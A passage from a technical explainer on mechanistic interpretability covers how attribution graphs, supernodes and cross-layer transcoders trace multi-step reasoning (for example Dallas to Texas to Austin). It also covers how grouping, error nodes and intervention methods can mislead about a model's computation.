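The method still works when $T_1$ also feeds the output directly. Suppose $T_3$ supplies 30% of the output's input, $T_1$ supplies 20% directly and $U$ supplies the other half. The influences are 0.5 for $T_1$ and 0.3 each for $T_2$ and $T_3$, which add up to 1.1. The edges that leave the group add up to $0.3+0.2=0.5$.

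For a group $G$ in general, the share is

$$C(G)=\sum_{s\in G}\;\sum_{t\notin G}A_{ts}\,r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the influence of $t$ on the output through paths that never return to the group, and $r_t=1$ for the output itself. The condition about returning matters because real chains can interleave. In the Copenhagen chain that Ameisen and colleagues found, for example, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and from there the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. Counting every exit from the Copenhagen group would count that evidence again each time it came back.

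Researchers can also measure a group's influence where input enters the group. They multiply each member's influence by the share of its input that comes from outside the group, then add the results. In the last example, all of $T_1$'s input comes from outside and none of $T_2$'s or $T_3$'s does, so the sum is again 0.5. The two measurements agree because, in the normalised graph, the influence a node passes to its sources adds up to the node's own influence. *Shapley Flow* (2020), a method for explaining the predictions of other kinds of model, similarly assigns credit to edges so that the total on a node's incoming edges equals the total on its outgoing ones.

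### How the supernode formula weights its members

A simplified graph needs one edge between two whole supernodes, such as Dallas and Texas. Ameisen and colleagues use a weighted average:

$$\text{edge}(S\to T)=\frac{\sum_{n_t\in T}\text{frac}_{\text{ext}}(n_t)\sum_{n_s\in S}A'_{n_t,n_s}}{\sum_{n_t\in T}\text{frac}_{\text{ext}}(n_t)}$$

$A'_{n_t,n_s}$ is the edge from source member $n_s$ to target member $n_t$, and $\text{frac}_{\text{ext}}(n_t)$ is the share of the target member's input that comes from outside its own supernode.

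Suppose Dallas supplies all of $T_1$'s input, and $T_2$ and $T_3$ each get theirs only from the previous link. An ordinary average of Dallas's share would be $(1+0+0)/3 = 1/3$, which would wrongly suggest that most of the evidence for Texas came from somewhere else. The formula gives $T_1$ a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, so the edge is 1 however many later links there are.

The correction can still understate Dallas's share. If $A'$ gives shares of a feature's whole input, and $T_2$ gets half of its input from Dallas and half from $T_1$, the formula gives $(1\times1+0.5\times0.5)/1.5$, or about 0.83, even though all the outside input comes from Dallas. The weights also don't reflect how much each member affects the answer. A feature for Texas law that got all its input from outside would count as much as $T_1$, even if it had no effect on "Austin". Multiplying each weight by the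 member's influence would fix this second problem.

Any measure of a group of features depends on which features are in the group, and researchers can now form groups automatically. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model short descriptions of the features in a Gemma 2 2B attribution graph and had it sort the features into groups called supernodes. On 100 two-hop questions about capitals, half with US states as the bridge entity and half with countries, the model produced a supernode for the bridge entity in 97 cases. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activations raised it.

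The sorting of features into supernodes uses only the feature descriptions, the prompt and the model's top predictions. It ignores each feature's layer and token position and the edges between features, which Patel and colleagues list as a limitation. A Texas supernode made this way could contain a chain of features, several parallel features or both, so a researcher would have to check the edges before claiming how much of the answer it explains.

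### What frozen attention leaves out

All these edge weights assume fixed attention. They include the information that a head moves from "Dallas" to "is", but not the reason that "is" attends to "Dallas". If the word "capital" helps direct attention there, it gets no credit for doing so. Attribution patching does include this effect, because its slopes are also calculated through the attention step, but it combines the effect with others in one total and doesn't show which features caused it.

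On some prompts, this leaves out the most important step. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) returns to a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph showed that features for "Sally" promoted the answer, but it did not show why the model attended to that name.

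Their method starts from the attention score, the number that a head computes for a pair of positions before it turns scores into weights. The score multiplies the residual stream at the attending position $q$ by the stream at the attended position $k$, through a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$. If SAE features describe both streams, the score splits into pairs:

$$x_q^{T}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j}a_i^{q}a_j^{k}\,d_i^{T}W_{QK}\,d_j+\text{terms for biases and errors}$$

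Each term pairs one feature at $q$ with one at $k$. In the Sally example, important heads responded to names in general and especially to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in these heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating the name and instead predicted common names for aunts.

Removing features one at a time overcounts the credit for a pair that only works together, just as it does for a chain. If two features together add 6 to a score and removing either one removes all 6, their separate effects add up to 12. It makes more sense to report the pair as one contribution.

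The method also has to link these scores to the edges of the graph. For features in adjacent layers, the part of an edge that head $h$ carries from position $p_s$ to position $p_t$ is

$$a_s a_t\left(v_t^{T}O_hV_hv_s\right)\cdot\text{attention}_h(p_s,p_t)$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the two features' decoder vectors and $O_hV_h$ describes what the head copies. With transcoders, features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of heads.

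A graph built this way explains attention better, but it has two drawbacks. Attribution through the MLP layers is no longer linear, so an edge may describe only the current prompt. And because every layer now has its own features, information that stays in the residual stream can appear as a long chain of features, which makes the graph more prone to repeated counting.

For example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour is red. In both cases, broadly similar features at "banana" provide strong input to the features behind the answer, but different heads carry that input. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. A method that freezes attention would give most of the credit to "banana" on both prompts, although only the colour changed.

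The method does not fully explain where a head attends. A head divides its attention among positions, so it may attend to "Dallas" partly because the other words scored low, and researchers still have to search for such effects by hand. The published examples also don't include a two-hop question like the Dallas one, so it is still unknown how much attention heads contribute to choosing the bridge entity in that question.

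### Error nodes and broken chains

Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes to their graphs. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops when it reaches one.

Marks and colleagues treat SAE errors similarly and tested how much they matter. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, but even this small share can contain information the model needs. Removing the residual stream errors badly disrupted the model, while removing the attention and MLP output errors did less damage.

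If the dictionary had no feature for $T_2$ in the earlier chain of three Texas features, the model would still compute that step, but the step's contribution to $T_3$ would come from an error node.

| Node | Influence with $T_2$ | Influence without $T_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| $T_2$ | 0.5 | missing |
| Error node | 0 | 0.5 |
| $T_3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $U$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

$T_1$ drops to zero, so pruning would remove it, even though ablating it in the real model would still remove half of the output's score. The edge leaving the Texas group is still 0.5, so the group's contribution to the answer is preserved, but its connection to Dallas is lost. A researcher might conclude that Texas first appears at the layer of $T_3$, with no earlier source, and so identify the wrong layer as the place where the model resolves "the state containing Dallas".

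When features explain only part of the input at each link, the losses compound along a chain. If features accounted for 90% of the input at every link, only 48% of the evidence at the end of a seven-link chain could be traced to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure these losses. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score counts only the influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. On a sentence about patent examiners, a CLT graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph from per-layer transcoders was almost as complete, at 0.78, but its replacement score was only 0.37, probably because its chains were longer and lost some influence to errors at each link.

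In the worst cases, an attribution graph can't trace what activated a feature. For example, when a user hid a request for malware in oddly spelled and capitalised text, nearly all the nodes at those tokens were error nodes, so the graph showed features related to refusing the request but not what had activated them.

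## Should features for the same entity in different layers be merged or kept apart?

The longer a chain of similar features is, the more places there are where an error node can break the trace. One remedy is to treat the whole chain as a single feature. Ameisen and colleagues show the benefits and drawbacks of this on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the expected answer is "Denmark".

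One graph uses a separate transcoder for each layer, and another uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The per-layer graph has a path of length 7 that consists entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, features at layer 1 replace them all by writing directly to the later layers.

The CLT graph also does not show how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the per-layer graph. If the original model works this way, the shorter CLT graph leaves out part of how the model gets from the city to the country.

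Researchers can merge features during or after training. A CLT merges them during training, as crosscoders and multi-layer SAEs do in different ways, so the dictionary never contains the separate features. A supernode merges them after training, and a researcher who doubts the group can split it. Wrong merges are therefore much harder to notice when they happen during training.

### What does merging gain?

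The most direct gain is a shorter path from the prompt to the answer. Let $A$ be the matrix of normalised edges, $o$ the output and $e$ a token of the prompt. The average path length weights each number of steps $k$ by the influence that travels along paths of that length:

$$\bar k=\frac{\sum_k k\sum_e (A^k)_{o,e}}{\sum_k\sum_e (A^k)_{o,e}}$$

For the Zagreb prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report an average of 2.3 steps for the CLT graph and 3.7 for the per-layer graph. The CLT graph therefore has fewer links for a reader to interpret and fewer features whose absence would break the chain.

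The replacement score $R$ follows evidence all the way back to the prompt, while the completeness score $C$ checks one link at a time:

$$R=\sum_e B_{o,e},\qquad C=\frac{\sum_t r_t\,(1-\varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t r_t}$$

Here $B$ is the influence matrix, $r_t$ is the influence of node $t$ on the output (1 for the output itself), and $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from error nodes. The CLT graph's advantage on the sentence about patent examiners was almost entirely in replacement.

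Shorter paths alone could produce this pattern. If errors supply 10% of the input at every link, a chain of seven Copenhagen features, with eight links between the token and the output, has a replacement score of $0.9^8$, or 0.43. A single Copenhagen feature needs only two links, so the score is $0.9^2$, or 0.81. Completeness is 0.9 in both cases. The replacement score is therefore higher for a shorter route, whether or not the model takes that route. Grouping the seven features by hand would make the graph easier to read, but it would not recover the evidence lost to errors inside the group.

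Some of the seven features may also be copies of one signal in the residual stream. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that when a feature persists across layers, each layer's dictionary can learn it again. *CLT-Forge* gives this duplication as a main reason for training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

### How much better are CLTs in other tests?

CLTs usually perform better than per-layer transcoders, but by less than the patent example suggests. In the joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers compared many designs on GPT-2. CLTs generally had better replacement scores at the same sparsity, even with equal numbers of parameters, though the per-layer results were not dramatically worse.

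The review also tested ways to get the same benefit with fewer resources. One adds a linear "skip" connection to each per-layer transcoder, so that information can pass through without activating a feature. This lowered reconstruction error on GPT-2 but did not improve replacement scores. Another, the incremental CLT, gives each feature an encoder and a decoder at every layer and adds up its activity from layer to layer. Incremental CLTs did about as well as per-layer transcoders of the same size, and incremental CLTs with skip connections did about as well as CLTs.

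The difference between cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders nearly disappears in image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that CLTs matched or slightly beat per-layer transcoders when each replaced the MLPs of an image classifier. Both did poorly when they replaced every layer at every position.

None of these scores measures mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which an interpretable stand-in computes its result the way the original model does. Ameisen and colleagues tested this more directly by making the same change in the original model and in the stand-in behind their graphs, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects in the CLT version had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with those in the original, and the differences grew over the following layers. Per-layer transcoders matched the direction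 of the effects about equally well. Their errors in size were smaller after one layer but grew slightly faster in the largest dictionaries. This test therefore doesn't clearly favor merging features across layers or keeping them apart.

Replacements built from quite different parts can closely match a model's outputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) kept only some of the neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the result. The reduced model predicted the original's outputs better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct must therefore matter little to the model's behaviour.

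### Right outputs by the wrong steps

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a very small example in which a transcoder gives the right answers by the wrong method. The original model computes the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two simple neurons per entry:

$$y_i=|x_i|=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Trained on random sparse inputs, a transcoder recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear again and again in the training data. Once it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature specifically for it:

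$$y \mathrel{+}= p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

The sparsity penalty explains why, since handling $p$ properly takes three active features, one for each entry, and the special feature replaces all three. The original model does not treat $p$ specially, so the transcoder has memorised something that the model did not.

The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. Take $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, and suppose no other feature is active. On $p$ itself, the special feature has activation 1 and gives the correct output, $(1,1,1)$. If the first entry drops to 0.5, so does the activation, and the output becomes $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$ instead of the correct $(0.5,1,1)$. In the transcoder, all three outputs depend on the first entry, but in the model only the first does.

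Olah proposes to penalise this during training by comparing Jacobians, the matrices that describe how each output responds to a small change in each input:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{Transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$$

In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah presents the note as preliminary. The toy model has only one layer, so it shows that sparsity can favour the wrong mechanism, but not that merging layers makes this worse.

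A toy model with two layers does test merging. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a hand-built network with four inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$. The network outputs "true" if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer computes

$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with $c$ and $d$. The second layer then combines the results:

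$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The sum reaches 2 only if both pairs differ, so $i$ is 1 in that case and 0 in all others.

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the network perfectly. The per-layer transcoder had a second-layer feature that read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. A graph of this CLT would show the inputs causing the answer with no intermediate step, although the real network can't produce the answer without one.

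### Why the training loss rewards shortcuts

The CLT's sparsity penalty makes this shortcut cheap. For a feature with activation $a_i$, Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty proportional to

$$\tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}\rVert\,a_i\right)$$

where $W_{dec,i}$ joins the feature's decoder vectors for all layers into one long vector, and $c$ is a constant. If a feature writes to nine layers with vectors of length 1, the joined vector has length $\sqrt9=3$. Nine separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 9. The tanh also levels off at 1, so writing to more layers costs almost nothing once a feature is strongly active. A CLT can therefore lower its loss by letting an early feature do the work of later ones.

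On the Dallas prompt, the same incentive could lead the CLT to represent "Dallas → Texas → Austin" as two separate connections, "Dallas → Texas" and "Dallas → Austin". Claude 3.5 Haiku's Dallas graph has a direct "Dallas → Austin" shortcut like this, and part of it might come from the CLT rather than from Haiku.

Real models show signs of the same bias. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that in GPT-2, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained together on the same data had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT features' contribution to the top output came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs the contribution built up steadily with depth.

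The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph included late features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and steering against them changed "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to them in the CLT graph, so the completion looked like pure memorisation there.

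Nobody knows which graph is right, because Gemma's true circuit is unknown. The verb features seem to be real and to affect the output, which is evidence against the CLT's account of this prompt. But one missing feature could also be an ordinary gap in a dictionary. The researchers acknowledge that the per-layer transcoders might have produced intermediate steps that don't exist in the model.

One proposal is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, which would raise the penalty for writing to nine layers from 3 to 9 in the example above. A commenter who tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3, an open model, saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. This would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but two reasoning steps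 within five layers of each other could still be merged into one.

Sparsely connected transcoders instead restrict each feature, during training, to input from a small, fixed set of earlier features. A researcher could then list the inputs to two Texas features on any prompt and compare the lists. The approach is still early, and sparse connections aren't necessarily faithful to the model's computation. Going directly from Dallas to Austin takes fewer connections than going through Texas, so a penalty on connections might even favour the direct route when the model goes through Texas.

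### Do features that look alike do the same thing?

Even without a CLT, a researcher can wrongly merge features that merely look alike. Comparing what each feature connects to is one way to check. The comparison starts from the virtual weight $V_{ij}$ between a source feature $i$ and a later target $j$, here counting only the path through the residual stream.

Millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have large virtual weights by accident, including pairs that are never active together. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) corrects for this by taking account of how the two features activate on real text:

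$$\text{TWERA}_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

The fraction is the average activation of the source, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. If a Texas feature has a virtual weight of 3 to a feature for guitar chords, but the two are never active on the same token, the TWERA is 0. If the Texas feature has a virtual weight of 0.5 to a feature for state capitals, and its weighted average activation is 4, the TWERA is 2.

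Ameisen and colleagues found that far more of the top-ranked connections made sense with TWERA than with virtual weights alone. But TWERA handles inhibition badly, because a feature that always turns another off is never active alongside it. It also leaves out attention. On the Dallas prompt, the Texas features at "Dallas" affect the "say Austin" features at "is" through attention heads, so TWERA would not capture that connection.

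In May 2026, Anthropic used TWERA to study features that look alike but have different effects when steered. When a model was asked the colour of grass, two features that both seemed to mean "green" were active on the same token. They promoted similar words and had similar top examples, mostly computer code about the colour. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other left it unchanged.

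Their strongest TWERA connections explained the difference. The feature that changed the answer led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other led to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that programmers use for colours, which suggested that it should matter when a prompt asks for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited that feature, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

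They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, and the researchers scored its position as

$$\text{normalised rank}=\frac{\text{rank}-1}{\text{number of candidates}-1}$$

A score of 0 is perfect, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

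| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top examples and TWERA connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Adding TWERA connections helped only modestly. With four candidates, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 moves the right feature from an average position of about 2.4 to about 2.1. The test also used only ten groups, which is a small sample. It shows that look-alike features can play different roles, but it doesn't measure the effect of depth, because both green features came from similar middle layers.

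Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives another example, from a CLT for GPT-2. The prompts had the form "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", with different starting years. Two features shared many top examples, and both promoted large numbers. One had much the same effect whatever the starting year, while the other had no effect for certain years. Merging them because of their shared examples would have hidden this difference.

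In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared each SAE feature's encoder vector with the model's input tokens and its decoder vector with the output tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, features tied to a coherent set of input tokens were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Features that promoted a coherent set of output tokens were almost absent in the first layers and accounted for more than half of the final layer's features.

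An early and a late "Texas" feature in Llama could therefore do different jobs. The pattern differs in Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for input and output tokens. There, both kinds of feature were common near the start and end of the network and rarer in the middle. Also, Liu and Deng counted features across whole layers rather than matching those for the same entity.

### A rule for grouping features

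A group of merged features should represent one step of the computation on one prompt. Features should be merged on that prompt when they respond to the same evidence and have the same effects on later features. They should be kept apart when they detect different references or affect different later features.

Features in a chain can rest on the same evidence without having identical incoming edges, because each feature gets its input from the one before. To check whether they do, a researcher has to trace the chain back to its outside inputs. If the later feature gets no new input from outside the chain, it only repeats or strengthens the signal. Merging the features also requires their effects to agree in sign.

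Three invented Texas features show how this works.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on "Texas" | yes | yes | yes |
| Active on "the state containing Dallas" | no | yes | yes |
| Evidence on the Dallas prompt | inactive | Dallas and "state" features | the layer 12 feature |
| Later features that read it | capital lookup | capital lookup | capital lookup |

On the Dallas prompt, the features at layers 12 and 15 can be merged because they respond to the same references, get their evidence from the same place, and feed the same lookup. The layer 4 feature is inactive on this prompt, so it isn't in the graph.

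All three features are active on "Fact: the capital of Texas is" and might even have the same inputs and effects on that prompt, but the layer 4 feature should stay separate because it detects only direct references. If all three were grouped, a reader might expect the whole group to respond to "the state containing Dallas" as well.

If the layer 15 feature mainly promoted the word "Texas" rather than feeding the capital lookup, it would belong in a "say Texas" group instead, even though it would still detect the same references as the layer 12 feature.

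The rule allows some merging for the Zagreb prompt, but less than the CLT does. Copenhagen features that only pass the signal along can form one group. Once a Denmark feature becomes active and feeds back into later Copenhagen features, those later features have a new source of evidence and belong in a second group. The graph would be shorter than the per-layer one and still show how the city and country features influence each other.

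### How manual grouping can bias the result

The rule still requires judgement, since two features never have exactly the same inputs and effects. Ameisen and colleagues choose the grouping criterion to suit the claim they are making, which is reasonable for a diagram but can make the claim look better supported than it is. They also include features with several unrelated meanings in a group if one of those meanings fits the prompt. For example, their Michael Jordan group contains a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name.

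Fixed rules for grouping features reduce this freedom. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) recorded where each feature in a graph was most active on a few related prompts. They then grouped features that had the same role and the same name. Features that detect a word have a different role from features that help produce it, so "Texas" and "say Texas" are separate groups.

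On the Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B, the rules placed 458 features in eight groups, while a published manual grouping placed 21 features in five. To compare the two, Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states, suppressed the features for each prompt's own state, and amplified the groups from the Dallas graph. The answer changed to "Austin" for 40 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the manual ones. It never changed to "Austin" with random features from the same layers.

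Such different groupings did almost equally well, so a successful swap is weak evidence that a group has the right members. It mostly shows that the group contains enough of the features that matter. The published example prompts for Dallas also either name Texas or don't refer to it at all. Adding a description such as "the state containing Houston" would help separate features that detect only the name from those that also detect indirect references.

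A single borderline feature can change what a graph appears to show. Suppose a feature for "various Texas locations" gets all its input from "Dallas" and directly supplies 20% of the input to "Austin". Putting it in the Dallas group gives the graph a shortcut that bypasses Texas, while putting it in the Texas group makes the answer look like two-step reasoning. Researchers should decide how to group such features before they measure any effects, and report the size of the shortcut under both groupings.

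## What can interventions show about features in particular layers?

Any rule for grouping features depends on what each feature does. Researchers test this by changing a feature and measuring the effect later in the network, but the result depends partly on the layer where they make the change.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, with intermediate values 21 and 42. For each of the three values, the researchers averaged the residual stream over many prompts with that value and over many prompts with a different one, then added the difference between the averages to the residual stream at a single layer. Replacing 21 changed the answer only when done about 71% of the way through the layers. Replacing 42 worked about 79% of the way through, and replacing 49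 worked only in the last few layers.

Late changes to 21 fail because the model has already doubled it. Early changes probably fail because the model has not yet added 4 and 17, so the two averages hardly differ. Similarly, a California signal that arrives after the model has looked up the capital of Texas can't change the answer to "Sacramento" through that lookup. If the signal arrives much earlier, the layers in between can cancel or strengthen it. A Texas feature that seems unimportant in one such experiment might therefore matter in another.

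### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

A CLT feature contributes to the MLP outputs of many layers, so researchers have to decide which of those contributions to change. Ameisen and colleagues use a method called constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and feature activations.
2. Choose a feature $s$, a multiplier $M$ and a range of layers. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, calculate a new MLP output:

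$$\tilde y^{\ell}=y^{\ell}+(M-1)\,a_s\,W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$$

3. Fix the MLP outputs in the range at these values, keep the recorded attention patterns, and let the later MLPs respond.

Here $y^{\ell}$ is the original MLP output, $a_s$ is the feature's activation, and $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$. Setting $M=0$ removes the feature, and $M=-1$ reverses it.

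Subtracting the feature's decoder vector at every layer while the model runs would be simpler, but it can count the effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 2 units of a Texas signal to layer 2 and another 2 to layer 3. In the original model, the layer 3 MLP produces its 2 units only because it reads the 2 units from layer 2.

| Method of removing the feature | Layer 2 output | Layer 3 output | Total |
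|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Subtract 2 at each layer during the run | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Constrained patching of both layers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the simple method, the layer 3 MLP's output has already dropped to zero on its own before the researcher subtracts another 2. This error can grow with every layer. Steering matched SAE features in several layers, as Laptev and colleagues did, carries a similar risk because each change remains in the residual stream that the next layer takes as input.

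Constrained patching prevents double counting but hides some effects, so its results depend heavily on where the layer range ends. For example, if the range covers layers 1 to 5 and the intervention weakens a feature in layer 3, the weakened feature can't affect the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5, because those are already fixed.

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its "Analytics" features support this answer mainly through features in layer 13 and later that help produce the letters. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13, then shrink as the intervention range included more of those later features. For each supernode they tested, they reported the range with the largest effect on the answer, so the published effects are best cases.

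Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range. After changing a layer 1 feature, the researcher computes the new stream, uses the CLT to find which layer 2 features are now active, adds their new outputs, and continues to the end of the range. This includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching leaves out. However, each round of encoding and decoding adds error, and the CLT's effects inside the range may differ from the model's.

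### Why direct edges are easy to confirm

An experiment can confirm an edge in an attribution graph almost automatically. With attention fixed, an edge $E_{s\to t}$ measures how much the source's decoder vectors contribute to what the target's encoder reads. Constrained patching changes that same contribution, so the target's pre-activation changes by about

$$\Delta h_t\approx(M-1)\,E_{s\to t}$$

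If the edge weight is 3 and the researcher flips the sign of the source feature's activation, the target's pre-activation falls by about 6. Ameisen and colleagues say that the experiment is guaranteed to confirm the edge when the range of layers in the intervention ends at the layer the target reads. It would do so even if the original model did not use the connection as the graph suggests.

The main test of a graph is whether an intervention has the predicted effects further downstream. Suppose that, according to a graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which activate "say Austin" features, which make "Austin" more likely. If the first connection is a direct edge, suppressing the Dallas features will weaken the Texas features more or less by construction. It is more informative to check whether the "say Austin" features also weaken and whether the answer changes, both of which happened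 in Haiku.

### How well do the graphs predict these effects?

Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts between graph influence and the effects of ablation on later features, so the graphs were fairly good at predicting which effects would be large and which small. Each ablation covered three layers, starting at the feature's own.

The researchers used absolute values, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graphs predicted the direction of each effect. A graph with activation and inhibition swapped could score equally well. The influence scores also include direct edges, which patching tends to confirm. Calculating the correlation only for pairs of features without a direct edge would be a stricter test of indirect effects.

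In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison of the original model with its CLT stand-in, where the effects of a change had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Two effects of equal size with this similarity would have an error of

$$2(1-0.8)=0.4$$

so at that point the stand-in probably gets the size of the effect about right, and most of the error is in its direction.

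Over later layers, the stand-in's predictions of a change's direction get gradually worse, and its predictions of the change's size can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect normalisation is responsible. The original model rescales the stream before each layer, which limits how far a change can grow, but the stand-in keeps the scaling factors from the original run. The graphs are therefore more reliable about a Texas feature's effects two layers later than 16 layers later, the distance between the first and last Texas features in the Gemma graph.

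### What do the large steering strengths suggest?

Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set them to negative multiples of their original activations. When they added features from another prompt, they often needed activations well above those features' typical values. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

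Suppose the model carries 10 units of evidence for Texas, and the known Texas features supply 4. Removing those features leaves 6 units, which may be enough for the model to answer "Austin". To cancel all 10, a researcher would have to multiply the features' contribution by −1.5, changing it from 4 to −6. This works only if the other 6 units point in the same direction as the known features. If they don't, the intervention leaves some of that evidence in place and adds a new, unnatural signal.

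A group of features can be important even if only a strong intervention on it changes the output. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" group had little effect, but multiplying its activation by −5 changed the output. The "say _A" group has only one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and affects the answer only indirectly.

The model may also counteract the change, which researchers call self-repair. If someone suppresses an early Texas feature, a later layer could work out Texas again from "Dallas". The late Haiku feature that makes "Austin" less likely when it is already a strong candidate could have a similar effect, because suppressing Texas would weaken that feature and push "Austin" back up. Ameisen and colleagues mention that initially inactive components could dampen a change in this way. Frequent self-repair would lower their correlation, but so would errors in the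 CLT, and the correlation alone can't be used to distinguish them.

### A different vector for each word at each layer

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, offers another way to intervene on one concept at different depths. It needs no SAE or transcoder, and it avoids the problem of matching features across layers because it starts from words in the model's vocabulary. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated

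$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial x_{t}^{\ell}}\right]$$

The Jacobian in brackets describes how a tiny change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would affect the final state at the same token or a later one. The average runs over pairs of tokens in 1,000 short texts. If $u_w$ is the unembedding vector for the word $w$, then the word's vector at layer $\ell$ is

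$$v_w^{\ell}=J_\ell^{T}u_w$$

Adding this vector at layer $\ell$ makes the model more likely, on average, to output $w$ at the current position or a later one. The logit lens uses $u_w$ at every layer, which assumes that $J_\ell$ is the identity. The Jacobian lens gives "Texas" a separate vector at each layer.

To exchange one concept for another, the researchers put the two words' vectors side by side in a matrix $V=[v_s\;v_t]$, measure how much of each the stream $x$ contains, and swap the amounts:

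$$c=V^{+}x,\qquad x'=x+V\left(\sigma(c)-c\right)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the two coordinates in $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If the stream contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

### Multi-step tests with the Jacobian lens

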